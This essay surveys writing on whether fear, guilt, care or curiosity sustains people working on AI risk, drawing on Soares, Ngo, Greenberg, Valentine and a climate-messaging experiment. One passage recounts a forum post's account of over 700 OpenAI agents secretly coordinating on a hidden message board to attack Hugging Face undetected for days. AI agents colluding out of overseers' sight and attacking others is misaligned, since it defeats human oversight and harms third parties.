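# Fear-driven and care-driven motivation in work on AI risk

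## The claim and where it came from

Much of the early work on AI risk, meaning here the risk that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, came out of two overlapping communities. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it, and the rationalist community is centred on the forum LessWrong. Since the mid-2010s, members of both have also written a good deal about the state of mind in which people do this work. A recurring claim is that people who work on AI risk out of fear or guilt burn out, while those who do it out of care or curiosity keep going.

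That sentence contains three claims, and any of them could be true without the others. The first is that fear and guilt wear people out. The second is that care and curiosity do not, or do so much more slowly. The third is that someone motivated by fear or guilt can learn to be motivated by something else. Care might exhaust people just as fast as guilt does, or it might protect them but be impossible to acquire by trying. The popular version also conflates how a motive feels, whether it wears people out, and whether it leads to good work. A medical student may dread every exam for six years and still qualify, and a researcher may spend a happy and energetic decade on a problem that never mattered.

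### Why the question comes up in this work

Unlike people in most jobs, someone who believes that AI could kill everyone within a decade or so cannot tell when the day's work is done, because there is always more that might help. In *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, a podcast episode from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez (2026) says that under such beliefs a weekend off can feel "morally indefensible". She gives board games and holidays as examples of time that could have gone to reducing the risk. She adds that the same people also wonder whether they are wrong about AI and are wasting their careers, which makes matters worse.

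When the arguments first convinced her, she felt a kind of high rather than dread, partly because the ideas were interesting, "almost like a good sci-fi novel". Therapists who treat people in this field told her that this high is common and that a constant low-grade state of emergency can follow it. So people do move between motives, but in this case they move in the wrong direction, from curiosity to fear.

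Anna Salamon had described the disruption in more detail six years earlier, in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020). Salamon worked at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and which some AI safety researchers credit with their choice of career. Over twelve years, she had talked with "small hundreds" of people who were starting to take seriously the idea that AI might end or transform everything. She guessed that coming to take this idea seriously often disrupts people more than losing a childhood religion does.

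Much of what it disrupted was small and ordinary. People who used to buy an occasional hot cocoa could no longer justify one, since the money might now do something important, and they wondered whether buying it meant they did not care. People went to the beach with friends and a guitar because it was on their to-do list, as good effective altruists who planned to avoid burnout, and found they no longer knew how to hang out. Some who had learned mathematics for its own sake stopped because decision theory or machine learning now seemed vastly more valuable. Others no longer saw any point in being at day jobs where they had once learned things.

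The beach case suggests that a good argument for rest may not fix the problem, because the person in it has already accepted that argument. The mathematics case complicates the popular claim itself, which groups care with curiosity, because the conviction that something important is at stake drives out curiosity.

Salamon's explanation starts with someone who has recently stopped believing in God and may doubt for a while whether it is worth getting out of bed or all right to care about friends. Both are still true, but the person's reasons for believing them depended on God, and working out new ones takes effort. She attributed some of the rest to the shock of contemplating death, one's own and everyone else's, and some to training, including CFAR's, that weakens people's habits of resisting drastic conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the comparison may be backwards, because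 finding an all-important cause gives a person an obvious reason to give up cocoa and losing belief in God does not.

Two other replies under Salamon's essay discuss motives more directly. Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong writer, recognised most of the symptoms but traced them to guilt and a sense of worthlessness that he already had. When depressed and suicidal friends leaned on him, he had likewise asked himself what right he had to rest. He suspected that the community attracts people with such feelings, who hope to redeem themselves by working hard enough. If he is right, some of the exhaustion in the field comes from feelings people had before they joined, and they would have become exhausted elsewhere too.

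The start of Rose Hadshar's story fits the popular claim. Hadshar lost an argument about EA, dutifully took a job they disliked, and gave it up after reading D. H. Lawrence's *Women in Love*. Later Hadshar realized that improving the world was part of what they wanted anyway, and returned to the work for that reason. Hadshar then deliberately tried to take the work more seriously and ended up unhappy, stressed and exhausted, despite wanting to help and knowing in advance that this might happen.

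All of this is recollection and impression. Salamon did not count cases or compare them with people in other fields, and people who took the arguments calmly had less reason to talk to her about them. The disruption also did not always last. Ben Pace, who listed many of the same symptoms from his university years, called them transitional and judged the overall effect on his life strongly positive.

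### Burnout and the four motives

The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases defines burnout as a syndrome caused by chronic workplace stress that has not been managed successfully (*Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, 2019). Its three dimensions are exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. The WHO does not class burnout as a medical condition and restricts the term to work, so it does not cover a student who lies awake over AI but has no job in the field. People in the field use the word more loosely. Spencer Greenberg, the guest on the 80,000 Hours episode, noted that it can mean a loss of motivation or just feeling too stressed to function.

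Herbert Freudenberger, who introduced the term "burnout", did not think that care was enough to protect people from it, which is a reason for caution about the popular claim. *The Burnout Concept as a Theoretical Framework for Investigating the Caregiving Impact* recounts that he developed the idea from watching volunteers at the St. Mark's Free Clinic in New York's East Village, which served drug addicts and homeless people. In his book on the subject, quoted in Frazer's *Burn-out*, he wrote that people in the helping professions are compassionate and caring, "which makes them especially vulnerable" to excessive demands. He thought that helpers who lose sight of their own limits will begin to burn out. *Should Burnout Be Conceptualized as a Mental Disorder?* points out that his work was autobiographical and qualitative, so it does not settle whether care protects people.

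Fear and care are easiest to tell apart as motives when the behaviour stays the same, for example when an engineer spends a Saturday testing whether an AI model deceives its users.

- **Fear:** she works mainly to escape a dreaded outcome, or the feeling of dread itself. When she closes the laptop, the thought that everyone might die comes back.
- **Guilt:** she works mainly to avoid feeling like a bad or failing person. She could go to the lake, but she would spend the day there despising herself.
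- **Care:** she works because she values the people or the future at stake. She wants her nephews to grow old.
- **Curiosity:** she works because the problem interests her. The model did something odd on Friday and she wants to know why, whatever it means for anyone's survival.

People act from a mix of fear, care and other motives. Rodriguez admitted to Greenberg that she works hard partly so that people will admire her and her manager will think well of her. Care is also not always the more pleasant motive, because the engineer who loves her nephews has more to fear than a colleague who only likes the puzzle.

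### Obligation or opportunity

The debate over motives is older than EA and started with famine relief. Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while refugees were dying in East Bengal. He argued that we ought to prevent bad things whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond, for example, should wade in even if it means muddy clothes. In his view, the duty is no weaker when the person in need is far away or when other people could help but don't. He concluded that, as the world stands, we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering.

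Singer granted from the start that people who burn out from overwork become less effective. He treated this as a limit on how hard to work, not as a reason to give up the duty.

In GiveWell's *Excited altruism*, Holden Karnofsky (2013) described a different state of mind. Karnofsky had left finance to co-found GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he said this had involved no sacrifice. He found the work more interesting than his old job, and the search for neglected causes motivated him. He hoped others would come to altruism out of excitement, without guilt.

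A reader asked Karnofsky what he would do if he woke up one day with a passion for soup kitchens and little for GiveWell. Karnofsky answered that he might well choose the soup kitchen. Singer discussed this answer in a 2015 book, in a passage reproduced in the EA Forum reference entry *Excited vs. obligatory altruism*. He asked why the decision would be hard for someone who simply followed his passion, and concluded that Karnofsky was partly motivated by reason. The exchange matters because it is about what people choose to work on rather than their stamina, since someone can be tirelessly excited about the less useful job.

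By 2017 burnout had become a standard argument in this dispute. Julia Galef (2017), in *Are you motivated by obligation, or opportunity?*, reported the opportunity camp's view that feeling obligated can lead to burnout or anxiety and leave people less able to help. She also gave the obvious reply that people wait their turn in line and do their share of the chores because they would feel guilty otherwise, rather than because they find it exciting. Galef treated the question of which approach does more good as empirical. Her impression was that thoughtful people drift from obligation towards opportunity over time, but there is little data to test this. The EA Forum entry cites an informal 2015 Facebook poll in which 57% of 68 respondents saw EA primarily as an obligation and 43% as an opportunity.

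*Moral Obligation and Moral Opportunity* applies the dispute to AI risk. It imagines a newcomer who feels that something is wrong with him unless he works on preventing extinction, and it suggests that he move his zero point, which would change how he feels about different lives but not how he ranks them. Someone might rank a devoted altruist's life above that of a person who sits on the couch and looks after plants, and both above a serial killer's. If the altruist's life counts as zero, the gardener's is negative and the gardener feels awful. If the gardener's life counts as zero, gardening is fine and altruism is a gain.

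The essay's author admits to having only "vibes and anecdata" as evidence for the benefits. A commenter argued that if a community esteems people who take such "opportunities" and withholds esteem from those who decline, the opportunities are still obligations, and newcomers will notice. This is a serious problem for the idea that people can switch motives by reframing, because a person can move their own zero point without moving anyone else's.

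### Guilt in 2015, fear in 2023

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, belonged to neither camp. In *Replacing guilt*, which opened a series of essays on 19 April 2015, Soares (2015) called guilt an unhealthy and inefficient motive that is especially common among effective altruists. In *altruistic motivations*, published that August, he rejected obligation because it relies on guilt and shame, and he rejected "exciting opportunity" as well. He wrote that a stranger who announces that $500 will stop a bomb from destroying Tokyo has not brought wonderful news. He wanted care to replace both motives, and argued that people should drop their obligations and help if they find that they need the world to be different. One reader objected that he had confused the question of whether duties exist with the question of which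 way of thinking about them works best, since a duty may be real even if guilt is a poor motivator.

Soares set out to remove guilt and shame, not fear. A reader could follow his advice completely, stop feeling guilty about rest, and still lie awake afraid. In the August essay he would call the stakes "terrific" only in the sense that the word shares a root with "terror".

Fear became the target eight years later, when Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, began a sequence of twelve posts with *From fear to excitement* (15 May 2023). He wanted to replace fear with excitement, though he granted that fear can get people started. His examples came mostly from ordinary life, such as stage fright, late assignments and not daring to ask someone out. In his introduction to the sequence, *Replacing fear*, he names Soares's series as his biggest inspiration and warns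 that his claims rest mostly on his own experience. He also treats guilt as one kind of fear, for instance the fear of being a bad person. On that view, getting rid of fear would also get rid of guilt, but nothing in Soares's series implies that getting rid of guilt would get rid of fear.

The two also disagree about the alternative. Ngo recommends excitement, but Soares found talk of excitement disturbing when lives were at stake. The 80,000 Hours episode, released on 28 July 2026, covers both fear and guilt. Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, describes fear as an alarm for short bursts of action and guilt as "dirty fuel", a phrase he credits to Stephen Zerfas. In Rodriguez's summary, the "clean fuel" is curiosity, excitement, collaboration and rewards. The list doesn't include care for the people at risk, although Greenberg says elsewhere in the interview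 that this is one of the things people value. The popular claim therefore draws on writers who were addressing different problems and recommended different remedies.

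## The case for replacing guilt and fear with care

Soares tried to explain how to stop feeling guilty and care instead, in thirty-nine essays that he grouped into "arcs". Akash's *A summary of every Replacing Guilt post* condenses each one to a few sentences. The order matters because the early essays take away guilt as a motive, and the later ones have to replace it.

### Taking guilt apart

Soares starts with people who feel guilty about nothing in particular, such as someone who has played video games for twelve hours and vaguely feels they should be doing something else. He thinks many of them have half-convinced themselves that nobody acts unselfishly. So he asks them to imagine living alone in the woods with a dog they raised from a puppy. A psychologist offers them a dollar to let him shoot the dog. He promises to erase their memory of the deal afterwards and alter their perceptions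 so that they still see the dog exactly as before. Most people refuse, even though they would never notice the loss. They care about the dog itself, and Soares wants readers to find out what else in the world they care about in that way.

Guilt can get worse when it becomes specific. Someone who used to feel vaguely bad about playing video games now feels bad about a particular thing they could be fixing. Soares admits this and suggests that readers who already have a specific guilt consider skipping the essay. He says many of the effective altruists around him already have one.

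They start with the second arc, which is about the word "should". In one example, someone wants an ice cream but thinks they should give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation. Soares asks them to imagine promising never again to do anything just because they should. A few people will feel relieved, and they can enjoy the ice cream. He expects most to feel a little hollow, because they wanted to help all along. If someone's reason for giving turns out to be that friends would otherwise think them mean, he asks whether it would be fine never to give again if those friends were certain to think them generous anyway. After a few such questions, people are left either with their own reasons for giving or with none.

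Ajeya Cotra, in *The missing mood about EA guilt*, defends people who take on a duty and feel guilty when they fall short of it. Most people choose not to join the army or foster at-risk children, but that doesn't make desertion fine for someone who has enlisted. Her point is a good reply to the usual consolation that guilty altruists hold themselves to a standard they would never apply to anyone else. It is a weaker objection to Soares, whose main complaint is that guilt is a bad way to get things done, whether or not people deserve to feel it.

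Soares develops that complaint in the third arc. As Akash summarises it, guilt is like a threat, which works only if nobody has to carry it out. Guilt works when the prospect of feeling terrible keeps someone from ever hurting a child, but not when someone feels terrible every night about watching YouTube and watches it again the next night. Soares tells that person to treat the habit as an experiment and each lapse as evidence about what doesn't work. They might discover, for instance, that they never manage to stop at midnight but can control whether they start at 11:30.

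Soares does keep one feeling that many people would call guilt. He once came home two hours late for a date without having phoned, and found his girlfriend worried. It felt like a punch in the gut, which he thinks was useful because it made him see at once what he had done, but he has never found a use for the days of regret that can follow.

By the end of this arc, three people had told Soares that he had broken their motivation. One had become less able to care about their work, another could no longer force themselves to work, and a third could no longer use guilt to motivate themselves. Soares replied that this was partly what he intended, but that he wanted to replace guilt rather than just remove it. The complaints show that a person can lose one motive without gaining another, which the popular claim leaves out, though three complaints are too few to show how common the problem is.

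### A replacement that is not gentle

The fourth arc is about where the new motivation should come from. Soares writes that seeing a beggar hurts, and that people escape the pain by looking away, handing over some change, blaming the political party they hate, or feeling guilty. He counts guilt as an escape because it can be easier to bear than the pain. He wants people to stay with the pain and turn it into resolve.

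Soares gives the example of a friend who had trouble caring about most people because they seemed shallow and spiteful. The friend had taught sixth grade, so Soares asked whether those same people had been worth an effort when they were eleven. The friend said yes, and Soares concluded that he did care, and had been protecting himself from the thought of what had happened to the children.

Soares also advises people in this arc not to let their mood depend on the state of the world, and to push themselves only as hard as is healthy and sustainable. In the final arc, though, he praises desperation, recklessness and defiance, which he calls "dubious virtues". His example of recklessness comes from his time as president of a student entrepreneurship club. Some visitors naively thought they were about to build the next Facebook, while others were competent and understood their odds so well that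 they could never commit. Soares wanted people to be able to enter the state that successful founders describe, in which they work feverishly for fourteen hours a day, while still knowing that they would probably fail.

He used to tell people that he was roughly 90% "defiance-fueled", but stopped because they usually joked that reverse psychology must work on him. By defiance he means the reflex a child has when his parents order him to finish his broccoli. He wants people to aim that reflex at death and other things wrong with the world, and thinks it is usually unhealthy to aim it at people.

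It is hard to tell how replacing guilt with defiance affects burnout. An engineer who works fourteen hours a day out of defiance may be just as exhausted as a colleague who does it out of guilt. Soares warned readers in a fragile state to consider ignoring his essay on recklessness, and he had written earlier that working yourself ragged is no virtue. His evidence that resolve lasts longer than guilt is his own experience. That is some evidence, but it may be unrepresentative, because people who tried defiance and collapsed are less likely to write a series recommending it.

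Ten years later, Soares gave the public milder advice. In December 2025, after he and Eliezer Yudkowsky had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he appeared on the podcast The Great Simplification. The host said the book had made some of the host's staff sob, and later asked Soares for personal advice. Soares said that many people who worry about where society is going tie themselves up in knots, which doesn't help. He recommended doing what you can, such as contradicting anyone who calls the outcome inevitable, and then leading a good life. He added that people have lived under the shadow of something terrible before.

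This is sensible advice for listeners who can do a few useful things and then stop. It helps researchers less, because doing "what you can" has no obvious end for them.

### Running away and steering

Ngo objects to fear more for its effect on people's choices than for its effect on their stamina. Ngo argues that fear stops people from starting things. Someone miserable about being single never asks anyone out, because a refusal would be terrifying, and a student avoids a big assignment because even thinking about it means thinking about doing badly. Fear is also a poor guide, since a person who wants "anything but failure or mediocrity" hasn't said what they do want. Finally, it puts people in conflict with themselves, and someone driven by fear now will probably still be driven by it when they are twice as successful.

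A commenter on the post added burnout to these reasons, arguing that working in fear is unpleasant, so people will do less of it and burn out faster.

Ngo supports his point about guidance with a geometric argument. If you are standing on a line between a place you fear and a place you want to reach, every step away from the first takes you closer to the second. Some decisions are like this. A teenager who is afraid of failing to graduate will study mathematics, and for most people graduating is the right goal anyway. But most decisions have many dimensions, such as what to study, where to live and whom to work with. There are then an enormous number of directions that lead away from what you fear, and few of them lead to where you want to go.

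Ngo gives no numbers, but they can be calculated. Suppose someone picks at random among all the directions that lead away from the feared place, and the goal lies directly opposite it, which is the most favourable case for fear. On a line, they are certain to head for the goal. The chance of heading within 45 degrees of it is 50% on a flat surface, about 29% in three dimensions, and about 1.5% in ten. Every one of these directions takes them further from what they fear, so they may well feel relieved whichever one they pick. Ngo thinks this is how people spend years on degrees they don't really want.

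The same could happen to someone who dreads human extinction. She could reduce the dread by working on a promising research problem, but also by taking the first job with "safety" in its title, or by never reading about AI again. Another commenter described a friend who was afraid of losing her job. The fear kept her from some mistakes but also from looking at how badly things were going, and she lost the job.

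I would put less weight on the geometry than on these cases, because frightened people don't choose at random.

An engineer who fears one particular accident knows roughly where to look for it. Excitement also gives people a direction, but it can be the wrong one, as in Karnofsky's hypothetical example of a passion for soup kitchens. One critic of Ngo's post blamed the race between AI companies on excitement without caution. The reply was that Google's talk of needing to keep up with OpenAI and Microsoft sounded more like fear.

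Ngo concedes that fear can get people moving, for example out of a small town or through the dull prerequisites of a subject they will later enjoy. He also claims that fear makes it hard to start, but that claim is about different fears. A man may put off asking someone out because he fears rejection, then do it because he fears dying alone. Ngo advises moving away from fear once things are under way. On this view, a frightened newcomer to AI safety hasn't made a mistake, but someone still frightened after five years should try to change.

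### Alarms and fuel

Greenberg argues directly that fear wears people out. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes hypervigilance as a state that prepares someone for drastic action against imminent danger. It is hard on the body and can even disturb digestion. That strain is worth bearing to escape a fire, but the danger from AI doesn't pass in an hour. People get frightened, work as hard as they can, crash, and then get frightened again. In her written summary of the interview, Rodriguez (2026) adds that staying in this state harms judgement.

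Greenberg compares such people with Olympic athletes. An athlete who cares only about winning still takes days off and varies her training, because constant maximum effort would injure her. The comparison is useful because it doesn't require anyone to care less about the goal. But coaches can time a runner to see whether rest has helped, while researchers on AI risk have no similarly clear measure of their progress.

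Vigilance can also sustain fear. Repeated exposure usually reduces a fear, but Greenberg has a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified of it. The friend constantly checks the weather and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he never learns that flying is safe even when he doesn't check. Rodriguez pointed out that flying is safe and that the same can't be said of AI, but added that following every piece of AI news doesn't make anyone safer either. Greenberg agreed, and guessed that at least 97% of the time the news only reminds people of a danger they already knew about.

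Greenberg took the phrase "dirty fuel" from Zerfas, who runs a company that offers meditation retreats. Ramseyer (2026) had already contrasted "clean" and "dirty" fuel that January in *Clean and Dirty Fuel*, with sports coaches in mind. On Clearer Thinking's *How To Pursue Goals without Striving* (2026), Zerfas explains the contrast with an example from his own company. After each quarterly planning session, he was on edge for days and slept badly because he feared missing the goals he had just written down. He learned to tell himself that he might fail and that he would not be hard on himself if he did. He kept the goals, slept better and took more risks.

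Zerfas defines clean fuel as mental habits that contribute to both productivity and well-being, and dirty fuel as habits that may increase productivity at the expense of well-being. Clean fuel is therefore better for people almost by definition. The definition doesn't settle whether care, excitement or defiance is clean, and advocates disagree about which motivations are good ones. Zerfas lists desperation among the dirty fuels, while Soares calls it a virtue.

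Greenberg concedes that dirty fuel often works. Many high achievers learned when young that they did better if they were harsh with themselves, and they are understandably afraid to stop. He doesn't think anyone can change motives at once, and suggests trying other motives on small, low-stakes tasks. Rodriguez asked how she could become curious about a subject she wanted to learn only to avoid being judged. Greenberg told her to look for some other reason to learn it, and admitted that she might not find one. His claim is much weaker than the popular one. People may be able to strengthen a motive they already have, but he doesn't say that they can create one.

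### Whether the dread is about AI

Valentine, a LessWrong writer who had been involved with CFAR, went further than any of them in a November 2022 essay. He argued that much of the terror about AI isn't really about AI. In his account, a person carries some old pain that feels unbearable. Thinking hard about the end of the world distracts them from the pain and also seems to explain why they feel so awful. But the thinking never addresses the pain, so they need to do more and more of it, as an alcoholic needs drink. Valentine drew on his own experience in 2015 and 2016, when everything he did seemed to affect humanity's survival, even how CFAR handled the garbage at its workshops, and he ended up close to suicide.

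By his test, you are not seeing your situation accurately if your body is in a state of emergency but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes. His remedy was to "get sober" by turning attention back to the body, slowly and kindly, until the original fear becomes bearable. He thought that until then, people's efforts on AI would make matters worse.

Ngo replied that decisions made out of deep fear are often counterproductive, and that paying attention to his body had helped him too. But he rejected the choice between drunk and sober, arguing that people can do good work while they gradually come to terms with their emotions. He expected that almost all important work in history was done that way. Valentine answered that he wasn't asking anyone to heal completely first, but he still saw basically no point in working on AI risk without dissolving this particular pattern,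 or at least learning to notice and stop it. Ngo objected to that for much the same reason.

Other readers disagreed about whether the description fitted them. One said it matched how he used to operate, and that the advice would have improved his health and his effect on the world. Another had used brooding about AI strategy as an escape, and found that being able to stop was an important step towards making progress. Two more said their inner lives were nothing like this, and one of them added that he still expected AI to wipe out humanity. Valentine's theory leaves little room for such people and is very hard to refute, because it counts the wish to argue about the real problem as a symptom of the addiction.

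Someone offered a counterexample to Valentine's test. You are locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days, and the door has a five-digit combination lock. At one second per attempt, you need up to 28 hours to try every combination. No single minute matters much, but you would be right to feel some urgency. Someone else replied that steady determination would help you turn the dials, but a pounding heart wouldn't. Both points seem right, and they narrow Valentine's claim to a more modest one, that panic is a poor state for slow work even when the danger is real.

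Where a fear comes from also doesn't show whether the danger exists. One commenter believed that two people he knew had anxiety disorders and were blaming their distress on the state of the environment. Even if he was right about them, the environment would still be in trouble. Valentine accepted this and said repeatedly that he wasn't denying the risk from AI.

Valentine (2025) returned to the subject more cautiously in mid-2025, in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He suggested that some people's doom-laden talk might be a cry for comfort that goes back to infancy, but said he wasn't sure that this was happening. He also argued that fear can exhaust people whether or not it comes from old pain. Frightening people makes sense if their house is burning, but if it is sinking into quicksand over decades, they will be just as trapped, and tired and scared as well. He thought burnout especially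 likely when a problem feels dire and nothing people do seems to affect it.

Like Ngo, he worried about steering. He complained that the community had organised itself around avoiding doom and no longer shared a picture of a good future, and he suspected that this had backfired. His main example was that CFAR had arguably helped inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI. That one episode has many possible causes, and it can't show that hopeful people would have done better. A reader of the 2022 essay had proposed a more direct test, which was to give two groups the same research problem, one in "doom mode" and one in "sober mode", and see which makes more progress.

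## The case for keeping some fear

After Greenberg called cycles of panic and collapse a bad strategy, Rodriguez, his interviewer, said she was still drawn to the idea that being frightened all the time is correct, because the fear is "proportionate to the truth". Greenberg accepted that the fear may be accurate. Cognitive behavioural therapists often ask anxious clients to weigh the evidence for a worry, such as that a friend who hasn't texted back no longer likes them. Greenberg thought this would be unhelpful for most people who fear extinction, because they have already weighed the evidence and concluded that things are bad.

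### Fear that fits the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky defended strong feelings on similar grounds in *Feeling Rational* (2007). He calls an emotion irrational when it rests on mistaken beliefs or on bad ways of forming them. If a hot iron is coming towards your face and you believe it is cool, your calm is irrational. If a man dreams that his dead brother is alive, his happiness ends when he wakes, and his sadness is then rational because no truth could take it away. By this standard, calm needs as much justification as fear. Yudkowsky adds that people sometimes deny facts to escape a feeling, so those who learn to face facts may end up feeling more. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 20% and feels nothing may not really believe the estimate.

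The economist Robin Hanson commented that strong emotions can suit a situation but also tend to go with bias, so people need better ways of telling which ones to trust. A later reply, *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational*, objects that no theorem of probability requires anyone to feel sad when their prospects get worse. On this view, emotions can help or hinder but, unlike beliefs, cannot be accurate or inaccurate. The reply's one example is that sadness about a high chance of doom can make people less productive at reducing that chance and tempt them to believe it is low.

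Philosophers of emotion distinguish whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is good for anyone. Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, calls an emotion fitting when its object merits it, and adds that its strength must be proportionate. If an evil demon threatens to torture you unless you admire someone who isn't admirable, admiration would be useful but not fitting. Conversely, a recently widowed parent might harm their children by feeling all the grief that the death merits.

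Mason takes the example of the widowed parent from the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson. They call it the "moralistic fallacy" to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it. A review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that a racist joke can merit amusement even if there are moral reasons not to be amused. An opponent of fear would make a similar mistake by arguing that fear of AI must be exaggerated because it wears people out. Rodriguez's thought involves the reverse mistake of inferring how frightened she ought to be from the size of the danger, and the widowed parent is a counterexample to that inference.

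Hardly any amount of fear would be out of proportion to a danger that threatens everyone alive, so the case for calm has to be that calm is useful. Mason notes that the goal of fear is to become safe from the thing feared. Someone afraid of a snake can step back from it, but someone lying awake over AI can't get away from the danger that night, even though she is also right to think there is one.

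In an essay from his series on guilt, Soares made the practical case against matching your mood to the state of the world. He imagined that people carry a "grim-o-meter", which they turn up when they hear about an earthquake in Nepal, and that they may feel guilty if they can't stay grim for long enough. That works for a film detective searching for a kidnapped child, who can relax once the child is safe. But the meter has perhaps a dozen settings at most, and the world has billions of people. It would either stay at maximum for the rest of your life or, if you rescaled it to humanity's normal ups and downs, swing with events that have little to do with your day. Soares would set it by the work in front of you, so that you get grimmer as the task gets harder and relax whenever you have the chance, and can look at the bad things in the world, feel resolve, and then go on a picnic.

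The point that grimness has only a few settings is the weaker part of this argument, because the highest setting could still be the right one. Soares's point about purpose is stronger. He thinks people have grimness so that they can buckle down, which they don't need to do at a picnic.

Greenberg made a similar point by asking Rodriguez to imagine a magic dial that controlled how much fear she felt. She said it was now totally clear that she would turn it way down, though not to zero. According to Greenberg, patients sometimes resist therapy because they feel the therapist is pushing them towards zero, which may not seem like the right level. Greenberg was the main critic of fear in that conversation, but he left room for some of it and wanted to know what the remaining fear would do for her.

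Nobody can simply set their own level of fear. One commenter on the reply to Yudkowsky argued that people can decide what to do but not what to feel, and another answered that they can at least influence their feelings indirectly. Having some influence over fear matters for honesty as well as comfort. Someone who thinks she must be as frightened as the facts warrant has a reason to keep her estimate of the danger low. She has less reason to avoid the evidence if she can believe the worst and still go on a picnic.

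### People whom fear moved

Another defence of fear is that it gets people to act when arguments have failed. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an EA Forum post from autumn 2026 by someone who works for an AI safety organisation, describes two frights. The first came in 2022 from Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. The writer found the list intellectually convincing but "didn't do that much about it". Over the next few years the writer got more involved in AI safety and came to find the extreme fears silly, such as the idea that an AI might decide to escape in the middle of a laboratory evaluation.

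Then, in the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI did something close to that. *Alone again*, another personal post on the forum, recounts how more than 700 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart set up a secret message board and used it to plan an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The attack ran for days before anyone noticed. The employee who had scoffed was now scared, but also felt "this edge of steel" where the doubts had been.

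This supports the case for fear only up to a point. After years of argument, the employee's estimate of the chance of doom, 5 to 15%, still came mostly from "vibes", and one event made the danger feel real. But the event was also evidence, so even a perfectly calm reader should have revised the estimate. The earlier fright had led to very little, and this time the employee, who already worked on AI safety, reports more confidence in that work rather than a change of course.

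The employee also admits having wanted an "emotionally tolerable position" and describes the old doubts as a protective buffer. This is the flinching from facts that Yudkowsky described, and it partly explains the employee's calm.

In 2022, Yudkowsky frightened people with an essay suggesting that humanity would probably lose and should try to die with dignity. One reader commented that it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They said that knowing the world is doomed by default, and that the experts can't be relied on to save it, motivates some people. The reader planned to set aside four days to see whether they could make any progress. They lived in Europe, knew of no organisations there to join, and expected alignment to be just a hobby.

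Another reader had also decided not to leave the problem to the experts, but was "kinda happy" to think they might live to see a utopia. Others reacted badly. One said seeing people upvote the essay made them feel they were going crazy, and doubted that it would make them happier or more productive. Another expected it to harm some readers psychologically. People who felt too discouraged to act had less reason to comment, so the thread can't show whether the essay moved more people than it put off.

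Greenberg mentions his grandfather, who had good reason to fear that the Nazis would take over the world and went to fight them. Greenberg argues that people have faced such threats before, and that some acted well while fear disabled others.

*Alone again* suggests a social use for fear. Its writer had felt the same loneliness at a wedding in London in March 2020, where guests were discussing their plans for the spring while COVID cases doubled every few days. The writer thinks people respond less to evidence than to one another. They see that nobody is alarmed and conclude that things are probably fine. If so, people who hide their fear may be misleading everyone else. But the writer had once felt less alone after a talk about giving to charity by Peter Singer, who took the stakes seriously in public without having to panic.

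### A test on climate change

Researchers have tested experimentally whether frightening people gets them to act, although they studied climate change and the general public. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven expert-suggested interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a gloomy message meant to produce negative emotions. Others, as the researchers explain in Scientific American, stressed the scientific consensus or asked people to imagine writing a letter that someone would read decades later. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a task that planted trees.

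A companion paper, *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide in 60 countries*, describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature. In the optional tree-planting task, participants screened numbers for particular combinations, which was dull and took concentration.

The gloomy message increased sharing the most, by 12.1% compared with the control group. The largest effects of any intervention on beliefs and policy support were much smaller, at 2.3% and 2.6%. But none of the eleven interventions increased how much of the tree-planting task people did, and several, including the gloomy message, reduced it. The gloomy message also reduced support for climate policies among people who were sceptical about climate change. The post that participants could share, as quoted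 in ACSH's *On Climate Change, We'd Rather Share Doom and Gloom Than Plant Trees*, was a tip about cutting food emissions by giving up meat and dairy at two meals out of three, and was not itself frightening.

One possible explanation is that frightened people doubted that screening numbers would make any difference. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* that even people who worry about the climate may do nothing because they believe their actions don't matter. Their study didn't test whether this explains the earlier result.

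The experiment is weak evidence about professionals. Its participants saw one message and then chose whether to spend a few minutes on a tedious task. An AI safety researcher has chosen the work, has the skills for it, gets paid, and has colleagues who will notice if she stops. Her fear may also last for years, and a single session can't measure the effect of that. The result is more relevant to recruitment. It suggests that an alarming essay will be better at getting people to share it than to study machine learning, and the reader with four days to spare may not be unusual. But getting people to share things is a large part of the job of informing the public.

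### Excitement without caution

Even if fear is a poor motive, its replacements may be worse guides. In the comments on Ngo's post, the critic who blamed the AI race on excitement without caution wanted people to use fear first, to work out what the problem is and admit it before taking action. Excitement could come afterwards. Another commenter thought fear could keep people alert for long periods and determined not to fail, and that a shock could make them stop rationalising and act. One of Ngo's supporters agreed that for some problems a mixture was probably better than either motive alone, with fear to keep people sober and excitement to keep them going. But in his experience, many people had far too much fear.

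The critic's order is nearly the reverse of Greenberg's, since Greenberg thinks fear prepares people for drastic action but is a bad state to think in. The two may have different lengths of time in mind. An hour of fear can make someone take a danger seriously, and she doesn't need to stay afraid for the months it takes to understand the problem.

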